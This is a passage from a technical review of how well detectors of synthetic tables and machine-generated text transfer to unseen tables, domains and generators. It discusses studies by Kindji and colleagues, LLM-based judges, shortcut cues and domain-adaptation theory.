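| Transformer | Flat text | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Eight of the ten detectors score 0.52 or lower on unseen tables. The best one on familiar tables, the transformer with normalised columns, falls from 0.77 to 0.51. Kindji and colleagues blame the encoding, which they consider too closely tied to details of each table, such as the number of columns and the set of categories. This fits the problem of meaning described above, since the detector could learn what was suspicious in slot 1 of the training tables, but slot 1 of a new table holds a different quantity.

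The two detectors that still work to some extent on unseen tables both use characters. Logistic regression on character trigrams scores 0.60, the same as the flat-text transformer, even though it ignores the order of the trigrams. Short fragments such as ":0." can appear in any table, while a run of three words usually contains a column name and will hardly ever recur in a table with different columns. Logistic regression on word trigrams did not correctly identify any synthetic rows from unseen tables.

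The transformer may not add anything over trigrams here. In their first study, Kindji and colleagues got 0.58 for trigrams and 0.56 for the text transformer on unseen tables. They still prefer the transformer because they think logistic regression has little room for improvement, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it in these experiments.

The detector's performance also depends a lot on which tables it faces. The flat-text transformer's AUC of 0.60 has a standard deviation of 0.07 over the three test groups, so its AUC on at least one group was about 0.56 or lower.

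On familiar tables, the best encoding depends on the generator. The transformer with normalised columns had an AUC of 0.92 on rows from TVAE and 0.86 on rows from CTGAN, the two older generators, against 0.76 and 0.62 for flat text. Flat text did better on the diffusion models, with 0.86 on both TabSyn and TabDDPM, against 0.82 and 0.74 for normalised columns. Perhaps the older generators make larger errors in the distribution of values, which ranks preserve, while the diffusion models' detectable errors are mostly in the formatting. Kindji and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a detector that uses only one encoding misses some of the evidence.

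### A transformer that summarises each column first

Kindji and colleagues next built a detector specifically for unseen tables, which they call the datum-wise transformer. A "datum" is one string with a column name and its value, such as `GPA:3.2`. The flat-text transformer processes the whole row as a single string of characters, whereas the new detector starts by processing each datum separately. For the student's row, it works like this:

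1. It splits the row into `Name:Comlan`, `Major:Biology` and `GPA:3.2`, and splits each of these into characters. Padding brings every datum to the same length and every row to the same number of datums. Each datum also gets an extra summary token.
2. It turns each character into a vector of 192 numbers and adds a code for the character's position within its own datum. The code for the letter "M" in `Major:Biology` is the same wherever the column is in the table.
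3. A first transformer processes each datum alone, so that the characters of `GPA:3.2` interact with one another but not with those of `Name:Comlan`.
4. The detector keeps only the summary token's vector from each datum and discards the rest. The row is now three vectors, one per column.
5. It adds one more summary vector, for the row as a whole, and feeds all four to a second transformer, which has no position codes. The final state of the row's summary vector goes to a small output layer, which gives the probability that the row is synthetic.

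For a row with $m$ columns, and leaving out the normalisation in the output layer, this comes to

$$h_j=T_1(\text{column}_j),\qquad r=T_2(\{h_1,\dots,h_m\}),\qquad p=\sigma(w\cdot r+b),$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two transformers, $h_j$ is the summary of column $j$, $r$ is the summary of the row, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability $p$. The braces matter. The second transformer takes the column summaries as a set, so reordering the columns can't change $p$.

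The position codes in step 2 are still necessary because the order of characters in a value carries information, even though the order of columns in a table usually doesn't. Without them, a datum would be an unordered collection of characters, and `elbow:201.1` would be identical to `below:1.012`, an example from Kindji and colleagues.

The detector is small. Its two transformers have three layers each, and its vectors are a quarter as long as those in the competing pre-trained networks. Processing columns separately also saves computation, because a transformer's attention step compares every character with every other, and several short strings contain far fewer pairs in total than one long string.

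In the *Schema Variability* study, Kindji and colleagues compared it with the flat-text transformer and with two pre-trained language networks, again on held-out tables:

| Detector | AUC on unseen tables | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BART, output layer trained | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TaBERT, output layer trained | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Flat-text transformer | 0.60 | 0.52 |
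| Datum-wise transformer | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Kindji and colleagues also tested BART, a general-purpose text model, and TaBERT, a relative of BERT pre-trained on 26 million tables and the text around them. They gave TaBERT each row as a one-row table, along with a description of the table written by GPT-4o mini. Despite its pre-training on tables, TaBERT reached an AUC of only 0.63 on the training data, and BART reached 0.59, so both did poorly even without a domain shift.

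The poor results surprised Kindji and colleagues. They think the cause is that TaBERT and BART learned to work with the meaning of text and tables, and a synthetic row can make perfect sense. The models' tokens may also be a handicap. In their first study, Kindji and colleagues suspected that splitting text into pieces of words, as BERT does, suits this task badly, and the two detectors that do better than chance both read individual characters. Fine-tuning all of BART raised its score by only two points, and the network mostly learned to tell one table from another.

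The gain from 0.60 to 0.67 is probably real, but the evidence for it is weak. Kindji and colleagues report an improvement in each of the three test groups but say that significance tests aren't reliable at this scale. If the two detectors were equally good, the new one would still score higher in all three groups one time in eight. The standard deviations, 0.05 and 0.07, are about as large as the gain. The datum-wise preprint does have some supporting evidence from the validation tables, which were also absent from training. On those tables, the average best AUC was 0.71 for the datum-wise detector and 0.62 for flat text, and the datum-wise detector's results varied much less between groups.

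At an accuracy of 0.59, the detector mislabels 41 of every 100 rows. Table adaptation, a form of training that penalises the detector for encoding which table a row came from, raises accuracy to 0.66 and AUC to 0.69. Even then, a row's score is not strong enough evidence to accuse anyone of fabricating it.

A user with a whole suspect table could cancel out much of the noise by averaging the scores of its rows. But the user would also need to know the average score for real rows of that kind, which a detector that has never seen the table can't provide. Scores might be high just because the columns look odd. Kindji and colleagues list row-by-row detection as a limitation, since some statistical properties only show up across several rows, but they didn't try to combine rows.

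### Does the order of the columns matter?

A detector that depends on column order is easy to evade, because anyone can rearrange a spreadsheet's columns. Kindji and colleagues therefore tested the detectors with the columns in their original order and then shuffled, with every value unchanged. They trained one version of the flat-text transformer on a fixed column order and another on a new random order for each row. They also ran the whole experiment on Black Friday alone, the largest of the 14 tables, which records shoppers' purchases. The results table gives AUCs.

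| Tested on | Detector | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tables | Flat text, fixed order | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Training tables | Flat text, random orders | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Training tables | Datum-wise | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Unseen tables | Flat text, fixed order | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unseen tables | Flat text, random orders | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Unseen tables | Datum-wise | 0.69 | 0.69 |
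| Black Friday, held-out rows | Flat text, fixed order | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Black Friday, held-out rows | Flat text, random orders | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Black Friday, held-out rows | Datum-wise | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Shuffling the columns of the Black Friday dataset reduces the fixed-order detector almost to chance. Its AUC fell steadily as Kindji and colleagues moved a larger share of the columns. Training the detector on random column orders doesn't solve the problem, because it then hardly learns to detect synthetic data on Black Friday at all. Shuffling doesn't affect the datum-wise detector, whose design makes it independent of column order.

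On unseen tables, however, shuffling the columns makes no difference to any of the detectors. The flat-text transformer has never seen these columns, so it has no familiar order to lose. The datum-wise detector's advantage on unseen tables therefore can't come just from ignoring column order. Training on random column orders also reduces a detector's reliance on position, but the flat-text transformer trained that way still scored 0.60. The advantage more likely comes from summarising each column on its own, though Kindji and colleagues didn't test that separately.

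The datum-wise score of 0.69 on unseen tables matches the version with table adaptation, while the plain version scores 0.67, so adaptation probably accounts for some of the gain over flat text. The *In the Wild* study describes the flat-text encoding as shuffled, but the later study gives the identical score, 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.07, for a fixed order. This discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, since both versions score 0.60 on unseen tables.

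The datum-wise detector scores 0.72 on the tables it was trained on and 0.69 on new ones. Unlike many text detectors, it loses little on unseen data, but its score is low even on familiar tables. When trained only on the Black Friday table and tested on other rows of it, the detector scores just 0.66. Well-tuned generators seem to leave only a faint trace in a single row, at least for a detector of this size.

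### Unseen tables from another domain

In the experiments so far, Kindji and colleagues didn't separate the tables by subject. A held-out table could therefore have a close relative in the training set. Higgs and MiniBooNE, for instance, are both about particle physics. To test transfer between subjects, Kindji and colleagues trained a datum-wise detector on all the tables of one of their three domains and tested it on the other two. The published version groups the tables as follows:

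| Domain | Tables | Real rows in total |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Adult, HELOC, House 16H, King | 98,468 |
| Finance | Bank Marketing, Churn Modelling, Diamonds, Black Friday, Insurance | 245,339 |
| Science | Abalone, Cardio, Higgs, Bike Sharing, MiniBooNE | 319,670 |

The labels are short for "Societal & Demographic", "Consumer & Financial Behavior" and "Science & Environment". The longer names make some of the choices easier to understand, but other placements besides HELOC and Diamonds are also odd. King, which lists house sales in a Washington State county, is under Social. Insurance, which contains people's medical costs, is under Finance, while Cardio, which is about cardiovascular disease, is under Science. Within Science, a detector has to rely on features shared by tables about shellfish, bicycle rentals and particle collisions.

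The AUCs for unaltered tables are:

| Trained on | Tested on Social | Tested on Finance | Tested on Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | – | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Finance | 0.48 | – | 0.50 |
| Science | 0.48 | 0.51 | – |

Every cell is between 0.48 and 0.51, so the detectors do about as well as guessing. Transfer is equally bad in both directions, whereas for text it was worse in one direction than the other. The researchers write that, as expected, "it does not work". Hiding the column names and adding noise to some of the synthetic training rows made only a slight difference.

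Kindji and colleagues attach a confidence interval of ±0.00 to every cell, and this is easy to misread. They got the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the test rows 500 times and recalculating the AUC each time. With $n$ real and $n$ synthetic test rows, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6n}}.$$

For the 98,468 real rows in Social and as many synthetic ones, the standard error is 0.0013. A 95% interval is then about ±0.003, which rounds to 0.00. The intervals show that more rows from the same tables would not change the result. They don't measure how the result would vary if the researchers retrained the detector from a different random start or picked other tables for each domain. According to the first version of the paper, they avoided retraining because they had limited access to computing power.

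The six cells are better evidence than the intervals. Three separately trained detectors were each tested on two domains they had not seen in training, and all six scores were within 0.02 of chance. A different random start might turn a 0.48 into a 0.52, but it seems unlikely to produce a useful detector.

It is less clear why the detectors failed. Kindji and colleagues suggest that transfer between tables is possible only when the tables are similar in meaning. They also acknowledge that these detectors had less training data than those in the main experiment, which probably contributed to the failure. Each detector learned from four or five tables, whereas the main experiment had about nine or ten outside each test group, some of them kept back for validation. For transfer to new tables, the number of training tables probably matters more than the number of rows. The Science detector had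 over 300,000 real rows to learn from, but they came from just five sets of columns, and it may have learned only those five.

Two further experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first would train a detector on four or five tables from mixed domains and test it on other tables. If it also scored about 0.5, the lack of training tables would be enough to explain the result. The second would train a detector on all but one of the tables in a domain and test it on the last one, which would fill in the blank diagonal of the matrix. If similarity of meaning is what matters, that detector should do better than chance. Because the domains are so loose, though, even a failure on the diagonal would be hard to interpret.

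In their conclusion, Kindji and colleagues claim to have shown that moving to a new table structure is harder than a domain shift alone. This goes too far, because every new domain in their experiments also came with new columns, so they never tested a domain shift alone. If anything, their results show that a new domain makes detection harder, since the AUC is 0.67 for new tables in general and about 0.49 for new tables from another domain.

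Their main claim is that they provide the first strong evidence that detecting synthetic tables in real-world conditions is feasible. The abstract of the first version added that this could be done "with high reliability", but that phrase does not appear in the published version. The weaker claim is defensible if "feasible" means better than chance. But the test conditions are easier than real ones in at least two ways. The detector was trained on output from the same generators it has to catch, and the test tables are popular public ones that resemble some of the training tables. An auditor would often face an unknown generator and a company's private table at the same time, and none of the experiments tests this "full shift".

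### Asking a language model instead

A person doesn't need training on a table of census records to notice that it lists a husband who has never married. A large language model has similar background knowledge, so it might be able to detect synthetic tables without training on the task. Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In each trial, the model received 20 rows with their column names and had to classify the sample as real or synthetic.

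The experiments used two tables of census data. Adult has readable entries such as "Craft-repair", while ACS Census stores its categories as numerical codes. The synthetic versions came from CTGAN, TVAE and a simpler statistical method, the Gaussian copula, all with default settings.

Gemini was right in all 50 trials on Adult. Llama labeled 98.3% of Adult samples real, whether or not they were, but labeled every ACS Census sample synthetic. Gemini was also perfect on ACS Census when given only the rows. But when Slokom and colleagues added summary statistics for the whole table, such as averages and correlations, it labeled all of the synthetic samples from CTGAN and most of those from TVAE as real.

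Gemini's explanations show what evidence it used. In the Adult dataset, each level of education has a fixed number, so a bachelor's degree is always 13 and tenth grade is always 6. CTGAN and TVAE break this rule, and Gemini picked out a row in which tenth grade had the number 4. CTGAN also gave the relationship "Husband" to people who had never married in 4.5% of its records. At that rate, a random sample of 20 rows has about a 60% chance of containing at least one such person, so a judge given 20 rows is much more likely to find a contradiction than a judge given one.

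Logistic regression trained on the Adult table itself had an accuracy of only 0.538 at separating real rows from CTGAN's. It weighs each column separately, so it can't easily detect an impossible combination of two columns. The two human annotators in the study noticed the broken education numbers. Slokom and colleagues scored each judge by the lower of its accuracy on real samples and its accuracy on synthetic ones, so a judge who always gives the same answer gets zero. The humans scored 66.4%.

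*TAB-AUDIT* (2026) addresses a related task, spotting tables of experimental results that an AI has made up for a scientific paper. Its most telling feature is the gap in perplexity between a table's skeleton, meaning its structure without the numbers, and the numbers themselves. This inconsistency lies within the table, so a detector wouldn't need to have seen the same columns before.

Gemini's perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 3,600 trials that Slokom and colleagues planned on Adult, 3,263 failed, mostly because the quota of calls to the models ran out. This left 8 to 12 trials in each comparison they report for Gemini. One of its scores on ACS Census, 25%, must come from getting one of four synthetic samples right. The generators were also easier to detect than the tuned ones that Kindji and colleagues used.

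Adult is also a poor choice for testing whether a language model can judge an unseen table. It is one of the most widely used public data sets, and much has been written about it online, so Gemini may well have learned in training that tenth grade is coded as 6. With a company's private table, the model would have to work out such rules from 20 rows that might themselves be fake.

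## Why can a detector that is nearly perfect at home fall to chance elsewhere?

A detector learns whatever separates the real and synthetic items in its training data. Some of these differences, called shortcuts, don't separate the two classes in the target domain. A detector that relies on a shortcut can be almost perfect in its source domain but no better than chance in the target domain, even when the two domains share another cue that it could have used.

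Other classifiers have the same problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a spam filter that is trained on someone's work email and then used on their personal computer. It may label many personal messages as spam, because nearly all the legitimate mail in its training data was professional.

### Shortcuts from the way a data set was built

The human and machine texts in a benchmark are usually collected in different ways, which can leave traces. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific documents from six popular resources. Line breaks were the strongest giveaway. Human texts extracted from PDF files kept the breaks of the original page, while each machine text was one unbroken block. A logistic regression on 27 superficial features reached a macro-F1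 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) between 0.833 and 0.997. On the three sets from arXiv, it beat every detector they evaluated.

Re-wrapping machine-written abstracts without changing a word reversed 20–27% of a public detector's correct decisions. For detectors whose training data contained the line-break cue, re-wrapping raised macro-F1 from 0.33 to 0.65 on benchmarks without the cue. A detector that gives every text the same label scores 0.33 on balanced data, so these detectors may have learned little besides the formatting. A score of 0.65 is still poor, so formatting wasn't their only problem.

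*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports similar results for Russian. A text's source separated the classes better than its style did, and changing only the formatting could flip the detector's verdict.

Cleaning the data removes only some of the shortcuts. Xia and colleagues removed the obvious giveaways from their texts, but their detectors still did little better than chance when moved from abstracts to news, so the remaining shortcuts must be in the language itself.

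### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a detector has two measurements of each item, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Within each class, they are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Synthetic items average 0.5 higher than real ones on $x_1$ in every domain, which makes $x_1$ a weak shared cue. They average 2 higher on $x_2$, but only in the source domain, so $x_2$ is a strong shortcut.

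A linear detector gives each item the score $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. How well it separates the classes depends on $d$, the gap between the mean scores of synthetic and real items divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the gaps on the two cues are $g_1$ and $g_2$, then

$$d=\frac{w_1g_1+w_2g_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}.$$

The AUC follows from $d$. Take a random synthetic item and a random real one, and subtract the real item's score from the synthetic item's. The difference has a normal distribution. Its mean is the gap between the class means, and its variance is twice that of a single score. The probability that it is above zero is therefore

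$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

In the source domain, $d$ is largest when the weights are proportional to the gaps, so the best linear detector has $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=2$. Its performance there is

$$d=\frac{0.5\times0.5+2\times2}{\sqrt{0.5^2+2^2}}=\frac{4.25}{2.06}=2.06,\qquad \text{AUC}=\Phi(1.46)=0.93.$$

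In a target domain where the second cue has no gap, the same weights give

$$d=\frac{0.5\times0.5+2\times0}{2.06}=\frac{0.25}{2.06}=0.12,\qquad \text{AUC}=\Phi(0.086)=0.53.$$

In a domain where synthetic items average 0.5 lower on the second cue, they give

$$d=\frac{0.5\times0.5+2\times(-0.5)}{2.06}=\frac{-0.75}{2.06}=-0.36,\qquad \text{AUC}=\Phi(-0.26)=0.40.$$

A detector that ignores the second cue has $d=0.5$ and an AUC of $\Phi(0.354)=0.64$ in every domain. The table compares these two detectors with the best linear detector for each domain.

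| Gap on the second cue | Detector trained on the source | Shared cue alone | Best for that domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (source) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The source-trained detector uses the shared cue, but in the new domain the second cue becomes noise that accounts for 4 of the 4.25 units of variance in the score. This noise obscures the small gap on the shared cue.

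The shared cue barely improves detection in the source domain, so training does little to favour it. The second cue alone gives an AUC of 0.921 there, and adding the shared cue raises it only to 0.928. Someone choosing between detectors by their source-domain scores would reject the one that transfers, because it scores 0.64 and the other scores 0.93.

More training data from the source domain wouldn't help either, because the weights of 0.5 and 2 are already the best for that domain. The failure therefore isn't overfitting in the usual sense of learning chance patterns in a small sample.

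A reversed cue also hurts a source-trained detector more than a missing cue does, even though the reversal makes the domain easier. When the second gap is −0.5, a detector that accounted for the reversal could reach 0.69, but the source-trained detector ranks the items worse than chance.

Real detectors use thousands of cues instead of two, and many of them are probably only partly shared across domains. That would produce the partial losses in accuracy that are common for text.

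### What theory guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. Apart from a term that allows for limited samples and shrinks as they grow, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda.$$

Here $h$ is the detector, one of some set of possible detectors, such as all the linear ones. The terms are as follows:

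- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the target error, the share of items that the detector mislabels in the target domain.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the source error, which is close to zero for most text detectors.
- $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ measures how far apart the domains are. For any two detectors in the set, take the share of items on which they disagree in each domain and find the difference between the two shares. The term is the largest such difference over all pairs of detectors, so it lies between 0 and 1. Measuring it requires no labels.
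- $\lambda$ is the error of the best joint classifier, the detector in the set with the lowest sum of source and target errors. It is the value of that sum.

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier.

1. Wherever $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a source item, one of them must be wrong. So they disagree on at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the source items.
2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ more of the target items.
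3. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. So its error is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus the share from step 2.

Adding these together gives the bound, since $\lambda=\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$.

If the source error is 0.01, half the divergence is 0.30 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the target error is at most 0.36. It could also be 0.01, because the bound covers the worst pair of detectors in the set and the detector in question may be far from the worst. A large bound therefore means only that failure hasn't been ruled out.

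For text, the bound is usually too large to be informative. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to separate unlabelled source and target items. If its error is $e$, half the divergence is about $1-2e$. An error of 1% in telling abstracts from news gives 0.98, so the bound would permit a detector to be wrong almost every time. Question answers are also easy to tell from news, so the bound would be similarly large, yet detectors trained on answers transfer to news fairly well.

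The bound is also uninformative in the two-cue example. If the second gap is zero in the target domain, the best joint linear detector mislabels about 16% of source items and 45% of target items, so $\lambda$ is about 0.61. Adding the source error of 0.15 brings the bound to 0.76 even without the divergence term, while the actual target error with a well-placed threshold is 0.48.

A small divergence does not guarantee that a detector will work in a new domain. If two domains contain exactly the same texts with the labels swapped, the divergence is zero, but a detector that is perfect in one domain is wrong about every text in the other. Only the $\lambda$ term, which is 1 in this case, reflects the problem, and it cannot be measured without labels from the target domain. Redko and colleagues found that most of the later bounds they survey also contain a term that cannot be estimated. They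 also list several proofs that learning can fail when the only target data available is unlabelled, which is often the situation for a detector's users.

### Do changes in language explain the losses?

If shortcuts cause the losses, a detector should do worst where the cues it relies on have changed most. Xia and colleagues tested this with 80 linguistic features, such as the frequency of passive verbs, pronouns and short sentences. For each feature, they computed the gap between the human and machine averages in the training data and subtracted the corresponding gap in the test data. They then correlated this shift with the detectors' accuracy.

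When the domain changed, passive voice had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at 0.30 for the DeBERTa detectors and 0.29 for the RoBERTa ones. Passive voice therefore accounts for at most 9% of the variation in accuracy (0.30 squared). Xia and colleagues suggest that abstracts are a poor source domain because they contain so many passives.

With 80 features, some will correlate with accuracy by chance. After Xia and colleagues corrected for this, no feature remained significant for changes of domain, while at least 15 did for changes of generator. They conclude that the drop in accuracy probably comes from a broad change in the language rather than one dominant cue.

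The null result is weaker than it looks, partly because the sample is small. Four domains give 16 pairs of training and test domain for each of the seven language models, or 112 accuracies. With that many, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to stay significant after the strictest correction, and the correlation for passive voice falls just short.

The other reason is that the measure can't detect a loss that is the same in both directions. If the shift from abstracts to news is +3 on some feature, the shift from news to abstracts is −3. If this difference ruins transfer equally both ways, low accuracy occurs at both +3 and −3, and the correlation is zero. The measure is therefore suitable for explaining why abstracts are a worse source than news, but it could miss a feature that causes much of the overall loss.

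The results also depended on the detector. When the generator changed, accuracy correlated with the frequency of "it" at 0.39 for RoBERTa but 0.24 for DeBERTa. This fits the shortcut account, because a change in a cue affects only detectors that rely on it. However, these are correlations. Xia and colleagues say that establishing a cause would require changing one feature at a time, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy did with line breaks.

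### Are the most useful cues the most fragile?

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four standard classifiers on 30 linguistic features, using two corpora from detection competitions. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, and some of its human authors deliberately disguised their style. COLING is larger and more varied, with texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and arXiv. The researchers then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, to find which features the detectors relied on.

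The detectors trained on the two corpora relied on very different features. On PAN, the most important feature by far was the diversity of parts of speech. On COLING, the leading features were the number of paragraphs and how much a text shrinks when compressed with gzip.

The COLING detector treated a text with only one paragraph as probably machine-written. The machine texts it identified correctly had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged, while the human texts it got right had a median of 17. In a sample of 10,000 texts, it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones as machine-written, a false positive rate of 74%, but its F1 score was still about 0.8.

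Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the features that best separate the classes in the source domain are also the most vulnerable to changes in domain, formatting or length. Their evidence is suggestive but indirect, because they didn't measure each feature's fragility and compare it with its importance. The errors they analysed came from COLING's own test data, so they show a weak cue failing within the source domain. Their main example, paragraph count, also differs in the same direction in all three corpora they describe, with human texts having more paragraphs on average.

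Detectors trained on either PAN or COLING showed little skill on the other corpus. The best PAN detector had an F1 score of 0.973 on PAN but 0.766 on COLING, where about 63% of the texts are machine-written and labeling every text machine-written would score 0.77. COLING detectors scored between 0.78 and 0.83 on PAN, where the same rule scores 0.78. The COLING detectors had little skill even on COLING.

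Some of the loss may come from a measurement problem. The study defines part-of-speech diversity as the entropy of a text's grammatical tags, and reports averages of about 2.3 for PAN and 12.0 for COLING. English taggers use around 50 tags, which limits the entropy to about 5.6 bits, so the COLING figure can't be on the same scale. If the classifiers received those numbers, the feature the PAN detectors relied on most was far outside the range they were trained on for every COLING text.

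### Cues that reverse

The same study includes the average of each feature for human and machine texts in three corpora, the third being Ghostbuster, a set of essays, creative writing and news. Several gaps change sign:

| Feature | PAN: human / machine | COLING: human / machine | Ghostbuster: human / machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers per text | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.55 | 2.13 / 1.38 |
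| Share of modal verbs | 0.015 / 0.009 | 0.012 / 0.014 | 0.012 / 0.011 |
| Different words ÷ total words | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 64 / 43 | 78 / 72 | 82 / 70 |
| Variation in sentence length | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 |

If a detector learned from PAN to treat discourse markers such as "however" as a sign of human writing, that cue would mislead it on COLING. The last two rows show possible shared cues, because human texts are easier to read and have more varied sentences in all three corpora. But the gap in reading ease ranges from 6 to 21 points, so even a cue that keeps its direction can lose most of its strength.

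Cues based on a language model's probabilities can reverse as well. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compares the perplexity of a text with its perplexity after shuffling. The difference was higher for one class on abstracts and for the other on books. If the reported effect sizes are rank correlations, as is usual for the test used, this feature has an AUC of 0.73 on abstracts and 0.39 on books. The sum of the two perplexities did much better, at about 0.95 and 0.93, but reversed almost completely in another domain of the same benchmark.

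Reversal is the only one of these mechanisms that produces an AUC clearly below 0.5. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports an average AUC of about 0.42 on unfamiliar topics for RoBERTa and for RADAR, a detector built with adversarial training. The study attributes this to overfitting on the vocabulary of the training domain. But vocabulary that had only stopped being informative would give about 0.5, so on some topics the cues must have pointed the wrong way, as in the last row of the two-cue example.

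### A shared signal in text

The shortcut account assumes that a detector could have learned something better. For text, there is good evidence that it could.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, asked 15 general-purpose language models to classify 1,000 human texts on a broad range of topics and 15,000 machine texts, with no training examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99.2% of the time on average. The researchers instructed the generators to write continuous prose without headings or lists, so formatting can't explain much of this accuracy. Gemini had no source domain in the usual sense, so it must have used cues that hold across many kinds of text. However, the human texts come from a public benchmark, which Gemini may have seen in training.

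Whether a signal is too weak to find also depends on the detector. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, averaged only 48.5% accuracy on the same task and labeled almost everything as human.

Machine text may also carry a signal that is shared across domains, because the software that runs a language model usually cuts off the least probable tokens at each step, while people sometimes choose them. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) found that machine text was easy to separate from human text in books, Wikipedia articles and news, with AUCs of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96. News was hardest, which the paper attributes to human writing in some domains already favouring probable words. This leaves a smaller gap between human and machine text, so the same signal can be present in every domain but weaker in some.

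Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, may provide the clearest sign that training overlooks a usable cue. They trained simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal representations of texts from five English domains. Detectors trained on the other four domains averaged 85.1% accuracy on arXiv abstracts, the highest for any target. But detectors trained on the abstracts averaged only 55.2% on the other domains, the lowest for any source. The abstracts therefore contain cues that work elsewhere, but a detector trained on them apparently relies instead on a stronger, more local cue, as in the two-cue example. Deleting parts of the representations also improved transfer, so the remaining parts must contain some shared signal.

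### What table detectors learn

Kindji and colleagues tested for shortcuts with a probe, a second classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal representation. They fine-tuned BART to separate real rows from synthetic ones, then trained XGBoost to predict which table a row came from, using BART's 768-number representation of the row. The probe was right 99% of the time, although BART's AUC on unseen tables was 0.52. A two-dimensional plot of the representations also showed a clear cluster for each table.

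Kindji and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relied mainly on each table's characteristics. That is plausible, but the probe is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

Every table in this experiment was half synthetic, so knowing that a row comes from Adult gives no information about whether it is synthetic. Table identity is useful only in combination with other features. For example, a network might learn that a certain number format is a sign of synthetic data in Adult but normal in Diamonds. That rule works on the tables in the training data and is useless for a table outside it.

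The probe's 99% accuracy is also unsurprising, since BART's input includes the column names. BART might well score about the same without fine-tuning, but Kindji and colleagues don't report that comparison. They do report the same probe on their datum-wise transformer, which gets an AUC of 0.67 on unseen tables. The probe's accuracy on that network was also 99% before table adaptation. Two detectors can encode table identity equally well and still transfer differently, so the probe's accuracy can't explain why one fails.

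### Which cause fits the text losses and the table failures?

Different causes of the collapse should produce different test results. If the detector relied on a shortcut that is missing from the new domain, its AUC falls towards whatever the remaining shared cues can support, while a detector trained on the new domain still does well. If a cue reverses, the AUC can fall below 0.5. If the signal shared by the two domains is too weak to find, even a detector trained on both does badly, unless it can learn a separate rule for each.

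The vanishing shortcut best explains why text detectors fail. The multilingual detector from M4 was more than 95% accurate on six of its seven languages, so $\lambda$ is below 0.10 for any two of those six. This doesn't prove that the languages share a cue, because a large network can recognise the language and apply a different rule to each. Gemini's result is better evidence of a shared cue. Detectors trained on one domain seem to rely on a mixture of shared and local cues, and the more they rely on local cues, the more accuracy they lose. Reversals probably cause the worst cases.

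For tables, no detector does well even on familiar data. The best one that Kindji and colleagues trained on all 14 tables mislabelled 31% of rows from those same tables when the synthetic rows came from all four generators. A detector with that error rate on each of two domains would have a combined error of 0.62. $\lambda$ may be smaller, since a better detector might exist, but nobody has found one.

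The same proportional loss of separation between the classes also looks worse in AUC when the signal was weak to begin with. If the scores are roughly normal, the formula from the two-cue example can convert an AUC back into $d$. RoBERTa's AUC of 0.9994 on its own corpus, HC3, corresponds to a $d$ of 4.6, and its 0.974 on ELI5 corresponds to 2.75. RoBERTa lost 40% of its separation but still ranked 97% of pairs correctly. The datum-wise transformer's AUC of 0.72 on its training tables corresponds to a $d$ of 0.82, and losing 40% of that would lower its AUC to 0.64.

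The transformer with normalised columns fell to chance on unseen tables where the character-based detectors did better, so a weak shared signal can't be the whole explanation. The transformer seems to have learned rules that worked only for the tables in its training data.

The chance results between subject areas probably combine both causes, since a faint shared signal is hard to tell from the peculiarities of four or five training tables. Reversal is harder to rule out, because four of the six AUCs are slightly below 0.5 and each one pools several tables and four generators. A detector that did somewhat better than chance on King and somewhat worse on Adult could score about 0.5 overall, and Kindji and colleagues don't report separate scores for each target table.

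Many of the text results are also ambiguous, but for a different reason. An accuracy of 57% could come from a vanished shortcut, a reversed cue or a faint signal, but also from a badly placed decision threshold.

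## When is the failure a misplaced threshold rather than a lost signal?

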